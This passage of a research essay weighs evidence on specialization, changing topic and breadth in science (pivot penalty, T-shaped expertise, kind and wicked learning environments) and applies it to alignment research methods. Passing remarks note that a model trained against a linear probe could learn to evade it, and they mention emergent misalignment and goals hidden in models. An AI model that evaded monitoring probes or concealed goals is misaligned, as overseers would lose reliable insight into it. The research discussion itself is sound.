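| Disappointing tests of SAEs (2025) | Using linear probes and building strong baselines | Lowering SAE reconstruction error |
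| Discovery of emergent misalignment (2025) | Fine-tuning models and testing their behaviour | Few |

New kinds of models and newly discovered behaviours mostly gave researchers more to study. Skills lost value when a simpler method did the same job, or when a test showed that a familiar measure of success meant little. MIRI's move away from agent foundations was a change of priorities, so it fits neither pattern.

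Mathematicians who had specialized in one subfield were also broader than many alignment specialists. Partial differential equations are a single subfield in the study, but researchers in that subfield use many techniques. The closest equivalent in alignment is probably interpretability as a whole. An interpretability researcher who knew both SAEs and linear probes could have learned something useful from the tests in March 2025, whichever method won. The same tests made much of the expertise of someone who knew only how to improve SAEs less useful. The mathematics study therefore supports depth in a subfield more than depth in a single method.

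Some alignment methods, such as fine-tuning, also apply to many problems. Teodoridis and colleagues say it is unclear what their findings imply for specialists in such widely useful tools.

New results in alignment are also a much less reliable starting point than the Soviet theorems were. Mathematicians can usually trust a published theorem once others have checked its proof, whereas early results for SAE probes seemed promising but looked weaker when compared with better baselines. A specialist may be better at spotting such problems, which would be another advantage of depth, but may also spend a year building on a result that turns out to be wrong.

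The specialists in the mathematics study had also built their expertise before they knew their subfield would speed up. A newcomer who chooses a fast-moving alignment method today has to learn it while it changes, often alongside many others who noticed the same opportunity. Newcomers lack the knowledge that let established specialists use new results sooner, and by the time they acquire it, the method may no longer be growing.

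## What does it cost a researcher to change topic?

When a method loses value, its specialists can stay with it or change topic. Bao and Li found that machine learning researchers who stayed close to their earlier work after 2012 lost impact. Changing topic has a downside too, and the largest study of it covers tens of millions of papers from every science.

### Measuring the distance of a move

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), call a move away from one's own earlier work a pivot. They compare the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author cited over the previous three years:

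pivot = 1 − (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) / (√(n₁² + n₂² + …) × √(p₁² + p₂² + …))

Here n₁ is the share of the new paper's references that are to journal 1, and p₁ is that journal's share of the author's earlier references. The fraction is called the cosine similarity. An author who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before has a pivot of 0, and one who cites none of the same journals has a pivot of 1. If someone's earlier papers cited two journals equally and the new paper cites only one of them, the pivot is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

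Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One, who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels, had a pivot of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third moved from the statistics of urban crime to forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

The crime researcher may have needed fewer new skills than the score suggests. Their earlier papers covered processes in which one event makes further events more likely, and the spread of viruses through networks. Much of that mathematics probably applied to an epidemic. The score measures how different the new literature is from the old, and that difference can be large even when most of a person's skills carry over.

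### The pivot penalty

Among 25.8 million papers, 7.4 per cent of those with the smallest pivots reached the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues call this fall in impact the pivot penalty. The average citation percentile also fell, from the 58th for papers with the smallest pivots to the 36th for those with the largest. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields tested, and in most fields the relationship has become steeper over time.

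These figures compare different people, and those who make large pivots may differ from those who don't. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same researcher. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the chance of reaching the top 5 per cent was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot of 1, the largest possible, than at a pivot of 0. Among papers by the same researcher, the difference was 4.1 points. In a sample from 2010, the differences were 7.8 points overall and 5.3 points for the same researcher. Based on the same-researcher figures, someone with an 8 per cent chance at a pivot of 0 would have a chance of about 3 or 4 per cent at a pivot of 1.

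Even a comparison within one person's work can't show why they changed topic. A researcher may put less effort into a side project, or may leave a topic after running out of good ideas. Either could produce a penalty even if distance from earlier work did no harm itself.

The penalty also applies to early-career researchers. Hill and colleagues again compared papers by the same person, holding recent publication rate constant. The penalty was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points from year ten. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the penalty shrinks with experience, and a simpler comparison of all the 2010 papers suggests it grows slightly. The study includes only researchers with at least five papers, so it has little bearing on a student who has published nothing.

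### What citations miss

Citations are a poor measure of value in alignment research. A developer may adopt a safety technique without citing anything, and a useful warning about a method may attract less attention than the method did. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty in some outcomes besides citations. Patents with larger pivots had lower market value, which Kogan and colleagues (2017) had estimated from the movement of the company's share price on the day the patent was issued. Papers with larger pivots were also less likely to be cited in patents.

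Failed projects rarely appear in citation data, so the researchers followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were. Counting the unpublished ones as failures would lower the chance of a highly cited paper at the largest pivots by a further third, from 2.2 to about 1.5 per cent. The study's supplement describes the reduction as two-thirds, apparently by mistake. This adjustment matters less in alignment research, where many influential results stay as preprints or blog posts.

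The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the preprint. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data but wanted more on the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

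In the published study, the penalty for changing topic is similar after two, five and ten years, whereas it should shrink over time if readers were merely slow to notice work by newcomers. It also remains when references are sorted into 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals. The benefits of changing topic are still mostly unexplored. For example, while writing a paper that few people cite, a researcher may learn a method that improves their later work.

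### When events force a move

Hill and colleagues used the retractions of 13,455 papers to test whether moving causes the loss. When a journal retracts a paper, people who have built on it may have to change direction, even if they did nothing wrong. The team followed people who had cited a retracted paper before its retraction, excluding its authors, and compared them with people who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

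After the retraction, the 18,505 people who had cited the paper at least twice made slightly larger pivots than the comparison group, by 0.037. Their chance of writing a paper in the top 5 per cent fell by 0.7 percentage points. Both effects were smaller among the larger group who had cited it at least once: 0.025 for pivot size and 0.4 percentage points for the chance of a top paper.

Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 gives a loss of 19 percentage points for a full-sized pivot, several times the loss in the ordinary comparisons. A typical paper can't lose that much, because its chance of reaching the top 5 per cent is far below 19 per cent to begin with. Forced moves may do more harm than chosen ones. Retractions may also do harm in other ways, for example if researchers lose months rechecking their own results or if readers lose interest in the whole topic. The test is good evidence that researchers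 suffer when a topic loses credibility, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from moving.

A smaller test in psychology has the same problem more obviously. In 2015, a large project repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 failed to replicate. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies pivoted by only 0.014 more than their comparison group, yet their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the drop by the extra pivot, as before, gives a loss of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise with so few people, but it again suggests that the failure harmed researchers in ways other than making them pivot. The disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 were more like these failed replications than like retractions.

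COVID-19 drew researchers to a new topic, often far from their earlier work. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID papers and 0.60 for other papers. The COVID papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become highly cited. Demand for COVID research was enormous, and COVID papers did better than other papers with pivots of the same size. But the researchers who pivoted furthest did worse than those who were already close to the subject, and the typical pivot was large enough to offset most of the gain from demand.

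The penalty was less consistent among COVID papers, appearing in 59.5 per cent of fields, compared with 89.5 per cent for other papers published that year. Some of these fields had only a few dozen COVID papers, so chance could explain part of the difference. It could also be that distance matters less when a subject is so new that hardly anyone has a head start. Emergent misalignment was that new in 2025, while RLHF had hundreds of experienced practitioners.

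### Reputation, depth and collaborators

A researcher who changes topic loses the attention of readers who know their name. To measure this effect, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readers should be similar. The penalty for changing topic was 3.1 points instead of 4.1, about a quarter smaller, so reputation seems to explain only part of the penalty. Its true share could be larger, because readers of a general journal may still follow only their own subject.

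Lack of depth is another likely reason. In "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the pivot study, argued that progress makes research harder to enter because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can train for longer or specialize more narrowly, and those who specialize need collaborators to cover the rest. Jones found that, over the decades, inventors became older at their first patent, worked in larger teams, and were less likely to change technical field from one patent to the next.

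Collaborators may not fully make up for a newcomer's lack of depth. COVID researchers seem to have tried this approach. Their papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was usual in their field, and unusually many of those authors had never worked together before. Larger teams and teams with new members had more impact, but within both groups, papers with larger pivots still had less impact than those with smaller ones.

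This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because when the study compares papers, it scores each paper's pivot as the average across its authors. If one newcomer with a pivot of 0.9 joins four experts who each have a pivot of 0.2, the paper scores 0.34, which counts as a fairly small move. In a large team with a high score, most people are new to the subject. A new co-author also need not know the subject any better than the person who is moving. The comparison therefore shows that a group of newcomers can't make up for missing depth by being large. It doesn't show whether one newcomer can rely on the depth of an experienced team, which is the question most people changing method in alignment research face.

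*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) argues that teams of specialists cannot fully replace researchers who change fields. It found that scientists who repeatedly explored unfamiliar areas kept innovating for longer, though they published less and have become rarer. It suggests that some benefits of combining fields arise only when one person has worked in both. For example, an SAE researcher who has also trained reward models might notice a connection that a specialist in either area would not think to mention.

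### One move or many

The pivot measure compares a paper with the researcher's work from the previous three years. Someone who leaves SAEs for RLHF and stays there would have large pivots at first, but small ones after three years, when all their recent work would be on RLHF. The penalty therefore describes the first papers after a move much better than the ten years that follow. The retraction test covers later papers, but the average move in it was tiny.

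Studies of topic switching follow whole careers but measure switching differently. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) examined 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. Physicists typically had three or four topics. The researchers then calculated how often a physicist's consecutive papers belonged to different topics.

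The most productive tenth switched less than average during roughly their first 12 years, and more than average afterwards. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people may switch early because their topics turn out to be too difficult or dull, so these patterns may not be a reason to stay on one topic early on. The sample also excludes everyone who left physics before publishing 50 papers. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, Zeng says the mechanism behind the correlations still "requires further investigation".

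Research on biomedicine gives more support to specializing early. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves over time. A one-standard-deviation increase in specialization was associated with 25.7 per cent more citations per paper. The reward was smaller for more experienced researchers, but specialization was not harmful at any career stage in the data.

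*Become a better you* (2021) measures how far scientists' mix of topics changed over their careers, and finds that larger changes tended to go with gains in impact. The paper explains that this is compatible with Zeng's results because how often someone switches topics is different from how far they move overall. A person who alternates between two topics for 20 years switches constantly but ends with the same mix they began with, while someone who spends ten years on one topic and then ten on another switches only once but changes direction completely. The gains may not have come from moving, since success may have given some scientists the freedom to move.

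The results differ again when the outcome is originality. Yang (2025) studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), the study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in topic switching made papers 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive. A paper scores as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it drew on. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reports that Yang also linked switching to novelty, but acknowledged possible losses on traditional measures such as citations.

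However, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the score reflects how scientists choose their references and can't show that a paper overturned established ideas. People who change topic are likely to cite differently from those who stay, so part of Yang's result could come from the score itself. Findings on how common switching has become also conflict, since Zeng and colleagues found that physicists now switch more often than their predecessors did, while Yang found that switching has declined. The evidence that a first paper on a distant topic tends to draw fewer citations is much stronger than the evidence about how changing topic affects a career.

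### How far apart are two alignment methods?

Nobody seems to have measured how far researchers move when they switch between alignment methods, and the journal-based measure would do it badly. Databases treat each year's proceedings of a conference as a separate journal, which can make researchers appear to change topic when they haven't. Hill and colleagues suspect this is why three computing fields show no penalty for changing topic. Preprint servers have the opposite effect, because each counts as a single venue however many subjects it covers.

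Suppose an SAE researcher's earlier papers split their citations equally between preprints and one conference's 2023 proceedings, and their first RLHF paper splits its citations equally between preprints and the same conference's 2025 proceedings. In this hypothetical case, the measured pivot depends entirely on how the database records the references.

| How the database records the references | Pivot |
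|---|---|
| All years of the conference count as one venue | 0 |
| Each year's proceedings count separately | 0.5 |
| Each year counts separately, and every preprint is listed under the proceedings where it later appeared | 1 |

The researcher would get the same three scores by writing another SAE paper with references to the same venues, so the measure can't distinguish the two choices.

When researchers entered a new field, out of 22 broad ones such as physics or computing, their average pivot rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. This increase gives a rough upper limit for topic changes within a field. SAEs, linear probes and RLHF all belong to machine learning, so moving between them should usually add less than 0.2 to the pivot. Among papers by the same researcher, a full-sized pivot was associated with a 4.1 to 5.3 percentage point lower chance of a highly cited paper. At that rate, moving between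 these topics would lower the chance by at most about one percentage point. The average chance across all papers is 5 per cent, so the loss would be noticeable but not ruinous. Going from agent foundations, which is mostly mathematics, to experiments on language models would be a change of field and would probably reduce the chance more.

How much of a researcher's skill carries over should vary more than these scores suggest. Someone who moves from SAEs to linear probes keeps the same models, activations and often the same problem, while someone who moves from SAEs to RLHF keeps little beyond general research skill and some of the engineering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from SAEs as a group, so its experience is a poor guide for someone who moves alone.

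Bao and Li found that impact rose most when a quarter to a half of the new work overlapped with the old, which suggests keeping part of the earlier work during a move. For example, an SAE researcher could start by studying what RLHF changes inside a model. Joining people who already know the new method should also help, although the team comparisons did not test this. If the setback mainly affects the first papers after a move, a researcher with five years of funding can recover from it more easily than one whose next grant or job depends on this year's results.

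## Do people with both depth and breadth outperform specialists and generalists?

An SAE researcher who learns RLHF while keeping up some SAE work becomes more T-shaped. Advice to become T-shaped can rest on two claims. The weaker is that someone with both depth and breadth does better than someone with only one of them, which could be true simply because more knowledge is better than less. The stronger is that breadth is worth more to people who already have depth. If the stronger claim is true, a person with limited time should build some of each. Otherwise, they may do better to spend their time on whichever is worth more on its own.

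### Depth, breadth and citations

In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tested both claims on published scientists. They randomly picked one author from each of 959 papers published from 2010 to 2022 in six broad fields, including computer science, and reconstructed what that person had published in the five years before that paper. Everyone they picked had at least three earlier publications, so the study leaves out beginners.

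Depth is the number of earlier publications in the new paper's subfield, with recent ones counting for more, on a logarithmic scale. Breadth depends on how far apart the author's topics are:

breadth = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs of topics

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the author's recent work. The distance dᵢⱼ is 1/3 for two topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for two in different subfields of the same field, and 1 for two in different fields. An author who splits their work evenly between two topics scores 0.17 if the topics share a subfield (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3) and 0.5 if they are in different fields.

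The outcome compares a paper's citations with the average for papers of the same type, year and subfield, so a score of 1 is average. The table gives the model's estimates for authors at the lower and upper quartiles of depth and breadth, after adjusting for career age, recent output, team size and open access. All four estimates are below 1 because a few heavily cited papers pull up the average.

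| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Broad | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Authors with both did best, but mostly because of their depth, which adds 0.17 or 0.19 to the score, while breadth adds 0.03 or 0.05. The model adds one to each citation score so that it can include uncited papers. Each standard deviation of depth went with an 8.2 per cent rise in this adjusted score, and each standard deviation of breadth with a 1.8 per cent rise. The extra benefit from combining them was 0.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −4.9 to 6.6. Only the figure for depth is clearly different from zero, so the study gives no real support to the stronger claim that combining depth and breadth brings an extra benefit.

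However, the comparison between "narrow" and broad authors is closer to one between fairly broad and very broad authors. In 2010–2014 the lower quartile for breadth was 0.585, which is higher than the score for an even split between two unrelated fields. Software assigns up to three topics to each paper in the database, so one paper can make its author look broad. An alignment researcher who split their time equally between SAEs and RLHF might score only 0.17 if the database put both in one subfield.

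The advantage of depth also overlaps with the pivot penalty. Depth includes only work in the new paper's subfield, so someone who has just arrived from another subfield has almost none, however experienced they are. The link between depth and impact was weaker when Nee and colleagues looked at a paper's chance of reaching the top tenth by citations, a measure that may matter more to a field that hopes for a few important results.

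### Inventions that people use

The stronger claim has more support when the outcome is practical. *Balancing breadth and depth of expertise for innovation* (Boh, Evaristo and Ouderkirk, 2014) studied inventors at 3M, an American manufacturer with a long record of new products. Inventors with breadth produced many inventions, though not necessarily influential ones. Inventors with depth tended to have more technical influence, which the study measured by patents granted. Inventors needed both to be highly valuable commercially, which meant turning their inventions into products that sold.

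Hwang, Singh and Argote (2014), in *Jack of All, Master of Some*, found a similar pattern in an online community where people proposed ideas for new products. People with broad knowledge had more novel ideas, but whether breadth also made their ideas more useful depended on having deep knowledge. The paper's explanation is that depth helps people combine what they know and recognize the constraints a solution has to meet.

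This may be why the results differ from those for citations. A paper mainly has to interest other researchers, while a product has to work, be possible to manufacture and appeal to customers. Some alignment work is more like a product. For example, a developer who wants to monitor a model with a linear probe needs one that detects the right property, uses little compute and keeps working after further training. A probe specialist who also knows reinforcement learning might foresee that a model trained against the probe could learn to evade it. Still, product sales and ratings of ideas are only loose proxies for research quality, and patent counts partly reflect which inventions a company decides to protect.

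### When a new tool arrives from outside

Microsoft sold the Kinect as a video game accessory that tracked players' movements, but researchers unexpectedly adopted it as a motion sensor. *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020) used this as a natural experiment, comparing researchers of similar ability who had no experience of motion sensing but differed in how diversified their earlier work was. The more diversified researchers were more successful at combining the new technology with what they knew and using it to produce influential work.

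Teodoridis also co-wrote the study of Soviet mathematics, in which specialists gained when new results arrived in their own subfield. The two findings are compatible because the Kinect came from outside the expertise of everyone in the comparison. Their existing expertise was little help in understanding motion sensing, but people who had worked in several areas had more places to apply the technology and probably more practice at learning unfamiliar material.

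For alignment, this suggests that breadth helps most when a method comes from outside a researcher's speciality, such as when a set of trained SAEs becomes available to someone who works on RLHF. An SAE researcher reading about a better way to train SAEs is in a position more like the mathematicians'.

The Kinect was also a finished device that researchers could buy and use without knowing how to build one. Google DeepMind's release of trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models resembles it fairly closely. Learning to train SAEs in 2023, when few people knew how, was a different task, so the Kinect result may not apply to it. The study also excluded motion-sensing experts, so it can't show what happened to them. Their counterparts in alignment are researchers whose own method has just gained an easier alternative.

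The Kinect study compared more and less diversified people, so it is evidence for breadth at a given level of ability but does not directly test the T shape.

### Depth early, breadth later

The relative value of depth and breadth may change over a career. In *The differential impact of knowledge depth and knowledge breadth on creativity*, Mannucci and Yong (2018) found that among people in Hollywood animation, depth helped creativity more early in a career and breadth helped more later. They measured creativity by awards and nominations. The data covered 231 full-length films made between 1978 and 2013 and 2,070 directors, producers, editors, composers and others in core creative roles, according to London Business School's *Creativity revisited*, Mannucci's own account of the research.

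Mannucci and Yong's explanation is that beginners need more complex knowledge of their field, whereas experienced people already have it and become set in their ways. Mannucci therefore advises employers to develop people's expertise first and broaden it in mid-career. He suggests that the common practice of rotating new recruits through several departments may get this order wrong.

But people may need to start acquiring breadth before it becomes useful. Mannucci's example of a creator who benefited from breadth is Tim Burton, who spent his early years trying different approaches and genres to little public notice, and drew on them in his later films. If breadth takes ten years to build, someone who waits until it is useful will start too late. Mannucci ends by urging new employees to spread their knowledge as widely as they can, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to employers.

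Experience may not make people rigid, either. Cassiman and Anckaert found that inventors who drew on their accumulated knowledge of a field produced more influential and more novel patents, according to a summary by IESE, a Spanish business school. They counted a patent as novel if it combined technical elements for the first time. In biomedicine, too, specialization did no harm late in a career.

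Breadth may help later in a career for reasons unrelated to creativity. Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell (2026), in *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills*, studied scientists in the pharmaceutical industry. Specialists were promoted faster at first, but once they became managers and had to coordinate other people's work, specialization held them back and those with broader experience advanced faster. This finding is more relevant to alignment researchers who hope to lead a team that uses several methods than to those who intend to keep running experiments, because promotion is a poor measure of research quality.

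Obsolescence is another possible reason. *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors* (2026) finds that, among highly prolific inventors, specialists were less likely to contribute to a top-cited invention during the rest of their careers. The paper calls this evidence "suggestive" and consistent with specialists' knowledge going out of date late in their careers. If methods go out of date faster in alignment than in most patented technology, alignment specialists could face the same problem much earlier in their careers.

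### Who manages to have both?

People who learn quickly can acquire both depth and breadth in the time others need for depth alone, and older people have had more years to acquire both. Either group would probably do well anyway, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of ability or experience to the T shape. Success can also lead to breadth. An inventor at 3M with one profitable product might be invited to join other projects, and comparing inventors within one company cannot by itself show whether breadth led to success or the reverse.

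Nee and colleagues adjust for career age and recent output, but this only partly solves the problem, because two people with the same career age and output can still differ in talent. Following the same animators over time also helps, although people who stop getting film work disappear from the data. The study of prolific inventors tries to account for the kinds of inventor and technology that produce specialized careers, but it leaves out everyone who patented too little to count as prolific, possibly including people who patented little because they worked in too many areas.

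Nagle and Teodoridis matched researchers on ability, which is better than ignoring it but could introduce bias if the match relies on past output. Suppose that working in several areas reduces a researcher's output by a fifth. A diversified researcher with ten papers could have written 12.5 as a specialist. Matching them with a specialist who has ten papers would pair an abler researcher with a less able one, and part of the diversified researcher's later success would come from that difference in ability. Nagle and Teodoridis also found that age and intellectual freedom were associated with successful diversification. Researchers with secure jobs may be able to explore, and wait for results, in ways that a doctoral student can't.

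Selection affects even very large samples. *The Longevity of Innovation* reports that, among 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, late-career generalists produced highly disruptive papers about as often as early-career specialists did. Generalists publish less, so some probably failed to get a permanent job and never reached year 40. The disruption score also has problems, as its critics have argued. The study also found that scientists tend to resemble their supervisors in how widely they explore, so a generalist's success could owe something to the supervisor's contacts or reputation.

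*Diversification versus specialization in scientific research* (2019) removed differences in ability by comparing each professor's papers inside and outside their main field. It covered all Italian professors in the sciences, using their papers from 2004 to 2008. Papers outside the main field had a slightly lower median impact, but they did better in industrial and information engineering, which is probably the closest of the nine areas to alignment. The comparison misses the main benefit that the T shape is supposed to bring, because time in a second field might improve a professor's papers in their main field even if it produces mediocre ones in the second.

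A convincing test would randomly assign similar researchers either to learn a second method or to go further into their first, then compare their work some years later. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

### Paying for the crossbar

Becoming T-shaped may not be a good use of time, even if T-shaped people do better. Studies compare people who already have a given profile, while a person choosing what to learn has to give up some depth to gain breadth. Nee and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much depth is worth giving up. Going from narrow to broad raised a deep author's score by 0.05, while going from deep to shallow lowered a broad author's by 0.19. If both figures were causal, gaining breadth would lower a deep author's score once it meant losing more than about a quarter of the difference between a shallow and a deep record. The benefit of breadth may be zero, so the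 acceptable loss of depth could be smaller still.

How much depth a person loses by broadening also depends on how much they already have. On Nee and colleagues' logarithmic scale, ignoring the extra weight for recent papers, a researcher with three papers in a subfield would have 0.69 points less depth if two of them had been on something else (the logarithm of 4 minus that of 2). For someone with ten papers, the same change would reduce depth by only 0.20 points. The logarithmic scale is an assumption, but a reasonable one if researchers learn more from their first papers on a method than from their tenth. It gives a reason to broaden later in a career that doesn't depend on older people being less flexible thinkers.

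Breadth also needs continuing attention. *One foot in, one foot out* (2016) combined survey responses and patent records from people at IBM whose work connected the company with outsiders. Those who consulted a wide range of outside sources were more innovative only if they also gave more of their attention to those sources. People who concentrated on colleagues inside the company did well too. An alignment researcher who follows every group's papers but reads only the abstracts is unlikely to gain much.

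Working knowledge of other areas should take far less time to acquire than the breadth measured in most of these studies. Nee and colleagues count an area only if someone has published in it, but an SAE researcher could probably learn to fit and judge a linear probe within a few weeks without ever publishing on probes. That would have been enough to run the comparison that made SAEs look worse in 2025. Researchers can also draw on other fields by reading or collaborating. Nee and colleagues estimate that from 2010 to 2022, teams grew by 37 per cent and individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics, while the range of work they cited stayed about the same or widened a little.

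For the first few years of a research career, the evidence favours spending most of one's time on depth and limiting breadth to a working knowledge of the nearest alternatives. The case for publishing in a second area is better for established researchers, who give up less depth to do it, and for people who want to lead teams or build tools that developers will use. None of the studies shows how many years of depth should come first. The evidence that suggests putting depth first comes from careers in animation, an industry that changed more slowly than alignment research has.

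## Does experience in alignment research build reliable judgement?

Several years of deep specialization are worth more if they improve a researcher's judgement as well as their technique. Practice improves the judgement of chess players and firefighters, but does much less for people who pick stocks or forecast politics. Psychologists attribute the difference largely to the feedback people get from their work.

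### Kind and wicked learning environments

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving his opinion. His patients developed typhoid because he did not wash his hands between examinations and was infecting them.

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story, from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The physician's feedback was plentiful but misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and people can tell which judgement led to which outcome. Chess is a kind environment because the rules stay the same, the opponent replies to every move, and checkmate is unambiguous.

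Feedback can also stop too early. In another of Hogarth's examples quoted by Didau, an emergency-room physician typically sees only patients' short-term responses.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the situation where someone learns with the one where they use what they learned. In its example, a manager has seen how past employees' test scores relate to their performance, and now uses the test to choose among new applicants.

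| How the two situations compare | The manager's case | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match | The test predicted performance perfectly and still does | Kind |
| They match, apart from random error | The test predicts performance roughly | Kind |
| The new situation includes cases missing from the old one | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager has not seen how they perform | Wicked |
| The old situation included cases missing from the new one | The local university has lowered its standards, and the best applicants no longer appear | Wicked |
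| They overlap, but something systematic distorts the evidence | New employees got excellent mentors, which improved their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager relies on applicants' looks, which are unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Randomness alone doesn't make an environment wicked. With enough examples, the manager can learn how well a noisy test works on average. But the manager would learn nothing about low scorers by hiring another thousand high scorers. Change doesn't always make an environment wicked either, since people can learn a regular pattern of change, such as the seasons, from experience.

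Hogarth and colleagues say that people often assume the two situations match. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had seen opposite evidence on whether experience builds reliable judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them. Klein had found that firefighting commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no problem, and that this worked well.

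They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a joint conclusion in 2009. People develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
2. The person has enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

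Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for example, could recognize life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. By contrast, stock traders have little to learn from, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

An intuition feels the same whether or not it comes from skill, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

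They also found that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman was especially concerned about people who get ample feedback on short-term tasks and then make long-term judgements, where feedback is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Senior alignment researchers are often in this position.

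### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-term judgement by collecting forecasts about international affairs from 284 experts (Long Now Foundation, 2007). He says in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts considered 90 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

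Tetlock did find one consistent difference among the experts. Borrowing from the essayist Isaiah Berlin, he called people "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" if they drew on many smaller ideas and distrusted grand ones. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes had better calibration (events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time) and better discrimination (they gave higher probabilities to the events that did happen).

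Whether someone is a fox depends on how they reason, not on how many areas they have worked in. An SAE specialist who doubts the superposition hypothesis and tests rival explanations reasons like a fox. A generalist who has worked on SAEs, RLHF and agent foundations could still explain every result with one favourite theory.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by arguing that their strength is conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that this is hard to test. A government rarely adopts exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who is wrong can say that the condition was never met.

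They found another defence of hedgehogs more plausible. Hedgehogs make bolder predictions, so when something very surprising happens, one of them has often predicted it. Bold predictions also produce many false alarms, and whether the successes justify them is a value judgement. This matters in alignment research, where one correct warning about a catastrophe could be worth a great many mistaken ones.

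A later forecasting tournament gave the distinction less support. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who made forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The volunteers rated themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog, and their ratings did not significantly predict accuracy. A related trait, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views, correlated only 0.10 with accuracy, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in accuracy between people. Working in a team (0.30) and political knowledge (0.22) had stronger correlations. People may misjudge their own thinking style, so one self-rating can't overturn Tetlock's result, but it weakens the case for expecting better judgement from someone just because they call themselves a fox.

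The tournament also showed that some people are consistently good at forecasting. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and the two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation on the remaining questions. These questions stayed open for 109 days on average, whereas Tetlock's earlier experts forecast up to five years ahead. The organizers also updated everyone's scores whenever a question closed. Forecasting world events a few months ahead seems to be a learnable skill, at least for educated volunteers who keep at it for two years.

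### Sorting alignment tasks by their feedback

Nobody seems to have measured how well alignment researchers' judgement improves with practice, so the table is based on the kind of feedback each task provides.

| Task | When feedback comes | Main weakness of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Minutes to days | Some faults cause no visible failure |
| Finding a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model | Days or weeks | Goals that arise by accident may look different |
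| Improving a proxy metric | Hours or days | The metric may have little to do with the real aim |
| Predicting whether a method will work on the next model | Months | Few cases, each involving a modest step |
| Judging whether a method will hold for much more capable systems | Years, or never | Nobody has seen such a system |

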